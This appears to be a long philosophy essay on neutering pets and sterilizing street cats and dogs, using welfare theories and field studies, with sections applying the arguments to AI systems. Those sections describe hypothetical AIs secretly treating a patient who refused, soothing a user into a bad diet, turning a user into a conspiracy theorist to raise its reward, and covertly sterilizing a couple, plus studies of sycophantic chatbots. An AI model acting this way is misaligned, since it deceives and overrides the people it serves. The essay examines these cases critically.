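Some quality-of-life scales for pets produce a single score by adding up an owner's ratings. Suppose an owner gives a neutered dog 9 for comfort and 5 for enjoyment, and would have given the same dog 6 and 7 if it were intact. The neutered dog scores higher, 14 to 13. If enjoyment counts double, the intact dog scores higher, 20 to 19. The choice of weights changes the result even though the owner's ratings stay the same.

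Preference tests seem to let the animal decide how much each thing matters to its welfare. A researcher offers it two kinds of bedding and records which it picks, or measures how hard it will push a door to reach food or company. Appleby and Sandøe (2002), in *Philosophical Debate on the Nature of Well-Being*, point out that the choice might matter because it reveals what the animal feels, or because getting what it prefers itself makes its life go well. Either way, the test works only for options the animal can sample. A female in heat might push very hard to reach a male, but no researcher can offer her a choice between living ten years with her ovaries and eleven without them.

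### Scoring one spayed dog

Bess is an imaginary Labrador, spayed at eighteen months. The surgery hurts for a few days. She lives to thirteen, a year longer than she otherwise would have, and never gets pyometra. Her owner watches her diet, so she stays slim. She never mates or rears puppies. Whether the operation was good for her depends on how welfare is measured and on what her owner would have done instead.

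| Welfare measure | Compared with staying intact but being kept from males | Compared with staying intact and rearing a litter |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Better by a year | Better by a year |
| Pleasure and pain | Probably better, since she avoids confinement and frustration when in heat | Unclear, since she misses the pleasures of mating and nursing but also the pain and risk of birth |
| Satisfied desires | Better, if a desire she no longer has cannot be frustrated | Possibly worse, since she would have satisfied some strong desires |
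| Natural behaviour | About the same, since she would not have mated anyway | Worse |

The middle column is the usual situation of a pet in a town. Corr and colleagues note that an owner may keep a female indoors while she is in heat, so she misses her walks even if she has no sexual desires. They conclude that, if only mental states count, a frustrated intact animal is worse off than a neutered one that is not frustrated. The natural-behaviour row is more surprising because an owner who never lets an intact dog near a mate deprives her of most of what neutering would, although people often object to neutering on the grounds that it deprives the animal of a natural life. An objective-list theorist could still rate Bess lower by adding to the list, for example, the interest in an intact body that *The moral convenience of loving dogs* attributes to dogs.

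### Whether a missing desire can be frustrated

The desire row assumes that only actual desires count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a desire theory must hold. Bess may have wanted to mate before surgery, but afterwards she does not, so she has no such desire left to frustrate. She has lost the chance to satisfy it, but it is doubtful whether that is a loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and harmless drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you want it intensely every morning. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, you should start taking the drug, because you will satisfy a strong desire every day. Almost nobody thinks that is a reason to take it. And if creating a desire in order to satisfy it does you no good, then removing Bess's desire before she can satisfy it may not harm her.

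That argument would let a caretaker improve almost any life by removing whatever desires are hard to satisfy. In farming, for example, researchers bred a strain of blind chickens that showed fewer signs of stress than sighted chickens in intensive units. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) describe how ethicists then debated whether breeding such birds would be an acceptable way to improve welfare. It would be on a measure that counts only frustration, even if the farmer did nothing to improve the shed. John Hadley objects that an altered animal will still have some preferences unless it is completely unconscious, and that these can be the basis for moral claims against the alteration. This objection is stronger for a blind hen that may still want to explore than for Bess, because the operation does not interfere with her remaining desires for food, play and company.

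Unlike Bess, people make plans and have desires about their own desires. Her desire to mate was probably about a male she could smell, and she had no plans for the following spring. A composer may want to go on caring about music, and a drug that ended her interest would frustrate that wish even if she felt content afterwards. *Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals* discusses how hard it is to build one desire theory that covers both reflective people and animals that do not reflect. Without one, the claim that Bess lost nothing does not automatically apply to the composer.

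### Wants that shrink to fit

Bess lost her desire because her owner had already decided what she could have. People can also stop wanting what they cannot have, without surgery. Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour grapes* (2016, first written in the 1980s). In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare consists in satisfied wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not harm it. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it could not have them, so its indifference is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach.

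This weakens one defence of neutering. Bess's contentment counts towards her welfare on a hedonist measure, but her owner can't treat it as a sign that she approves of the operation, because she would be just as indifferent to mating if the operation had been a mistake.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women's lives. She had met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and saw nothing wrong with this, because they had never known anything else. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad grounds for social policy. She starts instead from a list of central capabilities, the things a person should be able to do. Terlazzo (2014) explains in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum considers some adaptation healthy, such as a child giving up the wish to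 fly like a bird. To distinguish the child from the women, Terlazzo says, Nussbaum needs an account of what people are entitled to expect. People disagree about how this test applies to Bess, who is like the women if dogs are entitled to mate but more like the child if no responsible owner could offer her that.

Nussbaum limits the paternalism in her view by asking governments to provide opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. Terlazzo replies that this secures only one kind of respect. It lets a woman live by her own convictions, but may still treat them as worthless when they conflict with Nussbaum's list. Serene Khader, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, would rather treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further and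 argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. These criticisms matter because limited options have helped shape everyone's preferences, so a caretaker who is allowed to discount adaptive preferences could discount nearly all of them.

### Scoring the woman who refuses treatment

An AI that measures welfare by lifespan will favour treating the seriously ill woman despite her refusal. If it uses a hedonist measure, the answer depends on how bad the side effects are and whether she finds out. Secret treatment scores better than open force on this measure, because she won't feel wronged by something she never discovers. That is a reason to distrust the measure, and many people refuse the experience machine for the same reason.

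A measure based on satisfied desires seems to favour her refusal, but her desires may conflict. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals to a sense of identity and abstract values. She may dread the side effects, want to see her grandson start school, and see herself as someone who faces death without fighting it. An AI that wanted to treat her could call the wish about her grandson her true preference. It could also influence her answer by how it phrased the question. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard the odds of surviving than when they heard the equivalent odds of dying. The AI might also argue that her refusal is an adaptive preference, perhaps because she has seen only badly managed treatment. On Khader's view, the proper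 response would be to offer her better care for the side effects and then ask again.

If autonomy is part of welfare, overriding a patient's refusal of treatment harms her in one way even when the treatment works. Suppose the AI predicts that she will live two more years without treatment, at 8 points of welfare a year, or five with it, at 6 points a year. Treatment then gains her 30 − 16 = 14 points. If she loses 10 points of autonomy by being forced, she is still 4 points better off. If treatment would give her only three years, it gains her 18 − 16 = 2 points, and forcing it on her leaves her 8 points worse off. Counting autonomy therefore rules out overriding her for small gains but not for large ones.

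A defender of intervention can also argue that overriding one choice may preserve more autonomy overall, since one forced treatment might give the woman three more years of running her own life. This reply is strongest when the choice she loses is minor or when she would otherwise lose the ability to choose altogether. It is weaker here because how she faces a serious illness may shape her life more than hundreds of later decisions, so her choices should not be added up as if they were equal. The number 10 was also invented, and an AI that chose the number itself could make it small enough to permit whatever it already favoured.

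A higher welfare score also does not settle what the AI may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference. On that view, autonomy would limit how anyone may pursue the woman's welfare, whatever her score.

### What an AI could gain by changing what people want

An AI that maximized reported contentment could raise its score by giving people what they want or by leading them to want what is easy to give. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, which is trained to increase her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health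 satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied. The assistant takes away her worries as Bess's owner took away Bess's desire, but Alice had asked it to keep her eating well.

Carroll and colleagues set out the incentive mathematically. Let θₜ be the person's state of mind at step t, including their preferences and beliefs. If the person judges each step by the preferences they have at the time, the AI maximizes

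U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and R is the person's rating of what happened. The AI's actions can change θₜ as well as the world. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same material +100. Over ten steps the AI earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, whereas leaving Bob alone earns nothing. The more steps there are, the more it pays to convert him.

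Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would remove that incentive, but if Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the AI met him, the AI would keep him one. A therapy chatbot with the same objective would encourage a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought if he endorsed them at the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would do nothing in many settings. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

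*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) extends this worry to "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards commercially or politically useful ends while seeming to serve those wishes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends it from single users to whole populations, whose values also change between generations. Kanwal and Tran argue that even asking people what they want changes what they want, so a developer cannot avoid all influence and has to decide which kinds are acceptable.

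Evidence from chatbots already shows that what users approve of can differ from what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,075 participants. Most people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, one that readily affirms their views, because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks, its users became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, for signs that the conversation might weaken a user's grip on reality or control over their own decisions. Examples include validating a belief in persecution or scripting a personal message for the user to send. Severe cases occurred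 in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms. This is only a correlation, but a developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would risk rewarding conversations that could harm users.

### Measuring human wellbeing for AI

Approval ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone cares about. A proxy may track welfare well in everyday use but fail once a powerful system starts to optimize it, because the system searches for any action that raises the score, including actions that help no one. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

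Several groups have looked for better measures. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one optional mode optimized for users' long-term wellbeing. Training would reward later outcomes, such as reduced regret or sustained progress towards a person's goals, and would penalize flattery that people later resent. But low regret does not show that a person or animal was treated well. Alice did not regret her diet once the assistant had soothed her, and no dog regrets being neutered. Rewarding progress towards goals could also hold people to aims they have good reason to abandon.

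The Flourishing AI Benchmark, introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), tests models on 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of human flourishing. Other language models act as expert judges and can score an answer on several dimensions at once, so financial advice can also gain or lose points for character and meaning. This guards against advice that serves one dimension but harms the others. But the benchmark measures the quality of answers, not what happens to people who follow them. People also disagree about which dimensions to include and how to define them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) uses a standard that many non-Christians would not accept as a description of their own good.

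Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose tracking physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, using what people report and records of how they live. They want flourishing to become a governing objective for AI systems, but warn that their measure is untested and not ready to serve as a reward function. Like Mellor and colleagues, they are wary of a single total, so they add safeguards to stop gains in one area from hiding unacceptable losses in another. They also want people to choose democratically what to measure. If autonomy were among the protected areas, an AI could not offset the woman's loss of control with extra years of life. People would still have to decide how much loss was unacceptable, and do so before the AI could influence their answer.

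## Sterilizing one animal to spare others

Owners and city authorities often sterilize an animal for the sake of other animals. A vet who had put down surplus stray dogs wrote in Vet Times (2019) that preventing wider suffering in the species could justify neutering a pet, but that the pet's own health and welfare could not. If so, a caretaker may sometimes harm one being to help others, even when that being gains nothing.

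This defence depends on a moral claim and on the factual claim that sterilizing some animals spares others. Free-living cats and dogs offer the best test of the factual claim, since researchers can count them before and after sterilization.

### Why partial sterilization can fail

In trap-neuter-return, people catch free-living cats, sterilize them, usually mark one ear, and release them where they were caught. Many cities prefer this to controlling numbers by killing cats. But the number of cats in a neighbourhood depends heavily on the food supply. *Domestic cat management in the UK* (a 2025 review) explains the problem in terms of carrying capacity, the number of animals an area can support. If births fall while the food supply stays the same, each remaining cat has more to eat, so fertile females have more kittens, more of those kittens survive, and cats from elsewhere move in. People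 also keep abandoning pets.

In *A Long-Term Lens*, Boone, Miller and colleagues (2019) built a computer model of street cats. Its starting figures show how strong the effect of kitten survival could be. Each fertile female has about five kittens a year. Before they reach six months, 90% of kittens die where cats are crowded and 75% where cats are scarce. Ten fertile females in a crowded neighbourhood would have 49 kittens a year, and about five would survive. If a vet spayed five of the females and the spare food brought kitten deaths down to 75%, the other five would have 24 or 25 kittens, and about six would survive, one more than before.

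On these figures a kitten's chance of surviving can rise from 10% to 25%, or 2.5-fold. If vets spay a share *s* of the females, the number of surviving kittens could therefore be as high as

2.5 × (1 − *s*)

times what it was before. This drops below 1 only when *s* is more than 60%. It is a worst case, because kitten deaths would not fall that far until cats had become scarce. But it also leaves out every cat that arrives from somewhere else.

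### Twelve years of counting cats in an Israeli city

The best field evidence comes from Rishon LeZion, a city of about 240,000 people near Tel Aviv. *Reduction of free-roaming cat population requires high-intensity neutering in spatial contiguity* (Gunther, Hawlena and colleagues, 2022) reports on the city's street cats from 2007 to 2018. The city neutered no cats for the first three years. From late 2009 it concentrated neutering in about half of its neighbourhoods, and from late 2014 it covered all of them. Vets performed more than 22,000 operations. Observers walked fixed routes in the autumns of 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2018 and counted the cats they saw.

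The table compares the neighbourhoods where the city had neutered the smallest and largest shares of cats by 2014.

| Neighbourhoods | Neutered in 2014 | Yearly change in cats, 2012–14 | Neutered in 2018 | Yearly change in cats, 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least neutering by 2014 | 19% | +21% | 69% | −8% |
| Most neutering by 2014 | 80% | No clear change | 77% | −8% |

Neutering 80% of the cats in a neighbourhood stopped the population from growing but did not reduce it while the surrounding neighbourhoods were mostly untreated. Gunther and colleagues think fertile cats moved in from those areas. Cat numbers fell only after the programme covered the whole city and had neutered over 70% of the city's cats.

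Even then, the remaining fertile females partly made up for the sterilized ones. Between 2014 and 2018 the number of fertile females that observers saw fell from 513 to 194, but the number of kittens fell only from 396 to 337, so kittens per fertile female more than doubled. Better food may explain this, and so may calmer males, since neutered toms fight less.

The study's evidence that neutering caused the decline is limited mainly to its timing, because no untreated neighbourhoods remained for comparison once the programme covered the whole city. Gunther and colleagues allowed for changes in human population and in the rubbish bins cats could reach, and they argue that a sudden change in abandonment or adoption is unlikely. Even after the city had spent more than a million dollars, observers counted 3,122 cats in 2018, only 3% fewer than in 2012.

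Living cats may have benefited before their numbers fell. During the half-city phase, residents' reports of dead cats dropped from about 325 to 200 a month even though there were more cats. In Seoul, *Beyond population size* (Cho, Byun and colleagues, 2026) found that neutered cats had about three times the odds of turning up again in a later survey. They may live longer or just stay in the same area. Cat and kitten numbers also fell at the Seoul sites between 2017 and 2025 as neutering increased, but the study had no untreated sites for comparison.

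### What speed changes in a model

Boone and colleagues' model simulated 50 cats, surrounded by 200 untreated ones, for ten years. When vets sterilized three-quarters of the remaining fertile cats every six months, over 80% of the population was soon sterile and the number of cats fell to about 26. That decline of roughly 6% a year is close to the rate in Rishon LeZion. When vets sterilized only a quarter, about 60% of the population was sterile and the number fell to 39, a decline of about 2.5% a year.

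Both programmes took about 100 operations, but doing them sooner greatly reduced deaths. Over the ten years, about 1,000 kittens died young if nobody intervened, compared with 290 under the slow programme and 32 under the fast one. The model probably overstates how well both programmes work, because it leaves out the longer lives of neutered cats and any increase in newcomers as a neighbourhood empties.

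The fast programme prevented those deaths almost entirely by preventing births. The females had 1,146 kittens without intervention and 38 under the fast programme. Spaying a cat in this model therefore saves few kittens' lives, and it is debatable whether the kittens that were never born are better off.

Few places are likely to sterilize 80% of their street cats. A 2023 Spanish law requires municipalities to manage street cats by trap-neuter-return. Luzardo, Manzanares-Fernández and colleagues (2025), who include officials at the responsible ministry, modelled the results in *Territorially Stratified Modeling for Sustainable Management of Free-Roaming Cat Populations in Spain*. About 20% of Spain's 1.8 million street cats were sterile at the start. With 40% sterile, the population would still grow to 3.4 million over 25 years. The government's plan aims for 50% to 70%, depending on the area,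 and in the model this reduces the population by 41% by 2049, or about 2% a year. The modelled population collapses at 80%, but Luzardo and colleagues consider that level unrealistic across much of rural Spain.

### Free-living dogs

*Managing free-roaming domestic dog populations using surgical sterilisation* (Fielding, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in dogs. The researchers matched ten sites in Goa, India, into five pairs and randomly chose one site in each pair for treatment. Vets sterilized 3,222 dogs, raising the share of sterile adult females to 58–66%. The surveyors who counted dogs over the next 26 months did not know which sites had been treated.

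Sightings of puppies fell by 40% at the sites where vets had sterilized dogs and by 17% at the others. The share of adult females nursing young fell by about a quarter at the treated sites and barely changed elsewhere. But sightings of adult dogs fell by 10% at the treated sites and 12% at the others. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference, so any effect on adult numbers in that period was probably small.

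Fielding and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most puppies in Goa die before adulthood anyway, so fewer births doesn't necessarily mean fewer adults. Fertile dogs also seem to have moved in, perhaps because sterilized dogs defend their territory less. The operation may still have helped the sterilized dogs, since surveyors saw fewer underweight dogs among them. Residents reported less barking but became more afraid of dogs, possibly because the campaign had drawn attention to them.

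*The impacts of dog sterilization campaigns in Thailand* (Slote, Lau and colleagues, October 2026) is more encouraging. It analyses counts from two rural subdistricts where a charity ran an intensive sterilization clinic and then continued on a smaller scale. The researchers estimated that the number of dogs per kilometre of road halved within four years, from about 10 to 5 in one subdistrict and from 3 to 1.5 in the other. However, nobody counted dogs on comparable untreated roads. Adult dogs in Goa became scarcer even without treatment, so part of the Thai decline may have had other causes. On the other hand, the Thai charity mostly sterilized dogs that had owners, which may have stopped a supply of abandoned puppies that continued in Goa.

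Results elsewhere are mixed. *Changes in free-roaming dog population demographics and health* reports that dog counts rose during a sterilization programme in the Indian city of Jamshedpur, although they were lower at the treated sites and fewer dogs arrived at the clinic with mange. Forecasts tend to be more optimistic than actual counts. *Optimizing dog population control strategies in Thailand using mathematical and economic modeling* predicts that a programme aimed at females could cut one Thai dog population by more than half in about four years.

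These studies provide much stronger evidence that sterilization prevents litters than that it reduces the number of adults. To reduce adult numbers, a programme probably has to sterilize most females over a wide area and keep going for years. Sterilizing one cat in a scattered programme still prevents her from having kittens, but a neighbouring cat's kittens may survive in their place.

Sterilizing males does even less for others. *Beyond Castration and Culling* (Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe, 2018) reports the common view that a programme would have to sterilize nearly all the males to have much effect, since a few fertile ones can father every litter. Yet almost half the animals that vets sterilized in Rishon LeZion and Goa were male.

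### Boonin's argument

None of this shows that vets may harm one cat to spare others, however many they spare. An animal charity wrote to the philosopher David Boonin asking him to fund spaying and neutering instead of campaigns against factory farming, because his money would prevent more suffering that way. The letter troubled him because he opposed factory farming for violating animals' rights, as he saw it, and he realized that spaying might violate them too.

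His target is the best-known theory of animal rights, which Tom Regan set out in *The Case for Animal Rights*. Boonin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any animal with a mental life that continues over time has a right to respectful treatment. Regan thinks that this includes at least normal mammals aged one or more.
2. This right forbids harming the animal merely because the results would be better overall.
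3. Spaying harms a cat.
4. In typical cases people can justify that harm only by its benefits to others.
5. So, in typical cases, spaying a cat is wrong.

The harm in the third premise is mostly short-lived: a frightening trip to the vet, the risks of anaesthesia and infection, and several days of nausea and discomfort. Boonin calls it more than trivial. He points out that if a company imposed the same harm on a cat to test a new shampoo, Regan would say it had violated the cat's rights. Sparing kittens is a far better reason than testing shampoo, but on Regan's view the size of the benefit to others makes no difference.

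A utilitarian, who thinks people should bring about the best total results, can reject the second premise and spay the cat. Someone who accepts Regan's theory has to find a different flaw in the argument.

### Is it for the cat's own good?

The simplest defence is to deny the fourth premise. If spaying does the cat more good than harm, it is like giving her a rabies shot, and Regan can allow it.

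Boonin doubted that the benefits were large enough. Mammary cancer seemed to him too rare to justify surgery in a cat that would never breed, and pregnancy seemed to trouble cats very little. A vet had told him that the only noticeable effect was more sleep. He made an exception for bulldogs, which breeders have given such large heads that birth can be dangerous.

On the fourth premise, the evidence is less favourable to Boonin than he thought, at least for roaming female cats, many of which probably gain more from sterilization than they lose. The premise is much stronger for a healthy male dog, who may gain nothing.

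Boonin also replies, without relying on medicine, that this defence makes the operation permissible only because it benefits the cat. The kittens that end up in shelters or on the street play no part in the justification. If the operation would leave a cat even slightly worse off, it would be wrong to sterilize her, however many kittens suffered as a result. That seems mistaken to most people who support spaying, including Boonin. The defence may therefore permit many of the right operations but omit the reason that matters most to the people who arrange them.

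Another way to avoid the argument is to operate early, since vets can neuter kittens long before the age at which Regan is confident that mammals have rights. But Regan wants people to give animals the benefit of the doubt when their rights are uncertain. And if a kitten had no rights, vets would be free to do many other things to her that Regan would never accept. Boonin also looks for a substitute for a cat's consent by considering whether she would agree to the operation if she understood its purpose.

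### Would the kittens be wronged?

Another defence of spaying holds that the kittens have rights too. Some philosophers think parents can wrong a child by deliberately conceiving it when they know its life will be short and full of untreatable pain. If kittens have a similar right not to be conceived into misery, the owner has to override either their rights or their mother's. Regan argues that when rights conflict and the harms are comparable, people should override the rights of the few to protect the many. When one side would suffer a much worse harm, they should protect that side even if it is smaller. A miserable life is worse than an operation, and a litter usually has several kittens, so both rules favour spaying the mother.

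Boonin doubts that there is such a right, because if everyone respected it, there would never be anyone who had it. He also doubts that most kittens' lives would be worse than no life at all. This second doubt is plausible for a pet's litter, some of which will find homes. It is less plausible for street kittens. Boone and colleagues assume that at least three-quarters of them die within six months, and a kitten that starves or sickens at five weeks has enjoyed very little that could make up for its suffering.

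His more important objection concerns who does the wrong. Regan's rules apply when a person must override someone's rights whatever they choose. An owner who spays a cat harms her, but if the owner leaves her fertile, the cat, not the owner, conceives any kittens. The owner also can't claim to be stopping the mother from violating the kittens' rights. On Regan's theory, only moral agents can violate rights, and a cat is not a moral agent because she can't understand moral reasons and act on them. Regan needs this restriction because without it people would have to rescue sheep from wolves.

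I think this objection works well for street cats but less well for pets, because an owner who lets a cat in heat outside is not a mere bystander.

An owner who lets an unspayed pet roam outdoors shares responsibility for her litter. But the owner could keep her indoors instead, so that responsibility alone does not make surgery the right remedy.

### Duties that come with keeping an animal

Evelyn Pluhar, another defender of animal rights, argues that people gave up the option of leaving cats and dogs alone when they domesticated them. In her view, taking in an animal creates duties towards it and its offspring. She says an owner who refuses to interfere is like parents who let a barely pubescent daughter have a baby out of respect for her autonomy.

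Boonin replies that special duties can make a permissible act obligatory, but cannot make a wrong act permissible. Buying medicine for a sick child abroad is optional, but it becomes a duty if you adopt him. If sterilizing him would be wrong, adopting him does not make it right. Pluhar's example also differs from sterilizing an animal to spare others, because the parents would keep the girl away from her boyfriend rather than have her operated on, and would do so for her own sake.

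Boonin's general claim is too strong. A parent, unlike a stranger, may send a child to bed or agree to an operation on the child, so taking on responsibility for someone does sometimes make new acts permissible. But parents have these powers to look after the child, and may not use them to sacrifice the child's interests to benefit others, so Boonin's conclusion still holds. The argument would also hardly apply to strays, which nobody has taken in.

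### The cat as an innocent threat

Boonin wanted to keep both spaying and animal rights, so he sketched a change to Regan's theory. If an infant is about to step on a button that will set off a bomb and kill you, and you can stop him only by killing him, most people think you may, although he has done nothing wrong. Some philosophers, such as Michael Otsuka, disagree. Boonin explains the majority view by saying that stepping on the button would be wrong if the infant understood what the button did, so you may prevent it as long as the harm you do is proportionate to the harm you prevent.

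He then applies the same test to a cat. It is seriously wrong for a breeder to produce more puppies than they can find good homes for. A cat cannot make sure that anyone will look after her kittens, so having them would be wrong if she were a moral agent. Spaying does her fairly minor harm and may be the only effective way to stop her from having kittens. On this account, people may spay her for the sake of others without treating her as a mere means to better results.

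The change would not generally permit harming animals for a good cause. It would not allow the shampoo test, because the cat in the laboratory threatens nobody. It also would not allow farmers to castrate piglets merely to improve the taste of pork. Palmer and colleagues say most countries still allow this common practice without anaesthetic.

Still, the analogy is weaker than it looks, because the bomb threatens someone who already exists, whereas the kittens would owe their existence to the act that supposedly harms them. Anyone who doubts that a being can be wronged by its own conception will doubt the analogy too. The test may also justify too many interventions. It would be wrong for a wolf that understood morality and had other food to hunt sheep, so Boonin needs to explain why people may not sterilize wolves to protect sheep. He might answer that wolves have no other food, but that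 answer would not cover well-fed cats that kill birds.

Whether sterilization is proportionate also depends on the facts. If spaying one cat prevents several short, miserable lives, a few days of discomfort seem a small harm by comparison. But if newcomers and better-fed kittens soon replace the kittens she would have had, the surgery does much less good. Corr and colleagues point out that the account does not cover a dog that is always on a lead or behind a fence, because that dog was never going to have puppies.

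### Bodies and offspring

*Inconvenient Desires* (Palmer, Corr and Sandøe, 2012) concludes that routinely neutering confined pets raises serious ethical questions when uncontrolled breeding is not an issue, and that for confined male dogs the medical harms may well outweigh the benefits. *Complete bollocks* (Badman-King, 2018) argues against that paper, drawing on fieldwork with strays in Romania, where many people resist neutering. The two papers may differ more in tone than in substance, because the Romanian strays, unlike confined pets, can breed freely.

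One right at stake is bodily integrity, which its defenders describe as an animal's claim to the body it was born with, including its tail, ears and claws. Such a right would explain why some people object to castration even when the dog feels no pain and misses nothing afterwards. The right need not be absolute. *The moral convenience of loving dogs* holds that an owner may override a dog's interest in an intact body for a strong and specific reason, after considering less invasive options.

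Some of those options are vaccines. One makes the body produce antibodies against the brain hormone that triggers sex hormone production, so the animal becomes infertile and loses most of its interest in mating. Another causes antibodies to attach to the membrane around a female's eggs so that sperm can't bind to them, but she behaves as usual. The choice of method depends on which interest matters most.

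| Method | Leaves the body whole? | Can the animal mate? | Can it have young? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the testicles or ovaries | No | Rarely wants to | No |
| Vaccine against the brain hormone | Yes | Rarely wants to | Not while the vaccine works |
| Vaccine against the egg membrane | Yes | Yes | Not while the vaccine works |
| Keeping males and females apart | Yes | No | No |

If only bodily integrity matters, any of the last three will do. If sexual life matters too, the egg-membrane vaccine is best. But none of them satisfies an interest in having young. A street programme using temporary vaccines would also have to keep catching the same animals.

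Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka accept that people may limit animals' interest in breeding. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should count as citizens of the societies they live in. Citizens have rights, but they also have to live on terms that are fair to everyone else. Where animals do not limit their own numbers, people may do it for them, because the community has to care for the young. But because the animals are owed membership, a society cannot stop all of them from breeding simply for convenience.

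Gary Francione would stop all domesticated animals from breeding. He thinks domestication is wrong in itself because it creates animals that depend on people for everything and that the law treats as property. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton say that people should care for the dogs and cats that already exist but produce no more, even if every future dog could have a loving home. On this view, sterilization serves to end domestication, whether or not shelters are overcrowded. It also places the burden of ending an institution that people created on each living animal. Donaldson and Kymlicka object that dependence is not degrading in itself, and that a history of mistreatment is a reason to treat domesticated animals better, not to bring about their extinction.

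*Sexual and Reproductive Rights for Domesticated Animals* (2025) argues that international law on human reproduction moved from controlling populations to protecting each person's health and choices, and that the law on domesticated animals should do the same. Animals would gain freedom of choice, association and movement, and access to health services. This is a useful corrective to programmes that count only sterilizations. But a cat that can choose a mate still cannot choose whether to have kittens, so someone else must decide whether she gets contraception. Under such rights, that person would have to justify the decision by her interests, but those interests could still conflict with the interests of other animals when shelters are full.

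### Harming one person for the sake of others

An AI that cared about people would also face such conflicts. For example, the seriously ill woman's treatment might be experimental, and an AI might predict that doctors would learn enough from treating her to save a hundred later patients. A utilitarian calculation might favour treating her by force or deception. Regan's theory forbids this because the AI would harm her merely to produce better results. Boonin's amended theory also forbids it, because her refusal isn't wrong and the threat to the other patients comes from the disease rather than from her.

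The amended theory would let an AI act against some people. For example, a man might be about to board a crowded plane without knowing that he has a dangerous infection. Like the infant, he is innocent, but boarding would be wrong if he knew the facts. An AI that controlled the gate might keep it shut, which is a small harm compared with an outbreak. Unlike the infant, he can understand a warning, and many people in his place would go home once they heard it. Warning him is a less harmful option that no vet has with a cat. The AI would need force only if there was no time to explain, or if he understood and tried to board anyway. If he did that, he would no longer be an innocent threat, and people already accept that others may stop someone who knowingly endangers them.

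Boonin's test becomes dangerous when the AI also decides what would be wrong. If a poor couple want a child, an AI might predict that the child will have a hard life, judge that having it would be wrong, and secretly give them a contraceptive. Its reasoning would follow the same steps as the argument for spaying a cat. But the couple are moral agents, so nobody has to imagine what they would be obliged to do if they could think about it. They can consider the prediction, dispute it, ask for help, or decide that a hard life is still worth living. Boonin warns that a rule against conceiving anyone whose life falls below some standard would have unacceptable results for many people.

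The couple can answer the AI if they can understand reasons and act on them, even if they are less clever than it is. A more capable AI should be better at explaining its reasons, and is no more entitled to skip the explanation. Moral agency is therefore a stronger protection against being overridden than intelligence is, although it does not protect someone who knowingly harms others.

Street-cat programmes show that some benefits arrive only if nearly everyone bears the burden. An AI that imposed a burden on only a few people might therefore harm them and achieve nothing. To achieve anything, it might have to burden almost everyone on the basis of a forecast. The Goan trial is a reason for caution about such forecasts, because surveyors did not find the decline in adult dogs that models had predicted.

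Moral agency also protects only those who have it. Boonin says his account would apply to humans who resemble animals in the relevant way, which would include infants and might include adults with severe cognitive disabilities. These people cannot contest the argument themselves, and guardians, courts and states have sterilized people in their position.

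## Substitutes for consent

A surgeon may operate on a patient who has consented, but seriously wrongs her by performing the same operation after she has refused. Pepper and Healey explain in *Interspecies Justice* that when a competent patient refuses life-saving surgery, her refusal settles the matter, rather than counting as one reason to weigh against the years she would gain. The surgeon may no longer cite the patient's own good as grounds for operating.

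Dogs, infants and unconscious adults cannot give or refuse consent, so caretakers look for substitutes. They may ask what the being would choose if it understood, or what it would have chosen when it still could. They may also watch whether it resists, or act on the expectation that it will be glad afterwards.

### What it would choose if it understood

Hypothetical consent is the agreement a being would give if it were informed and able to decide. Doctors rely on it when a patient arrives unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. Almost anyone in her place would agree to the transfusion, and it would be wrong to let her die because she cannot consent.

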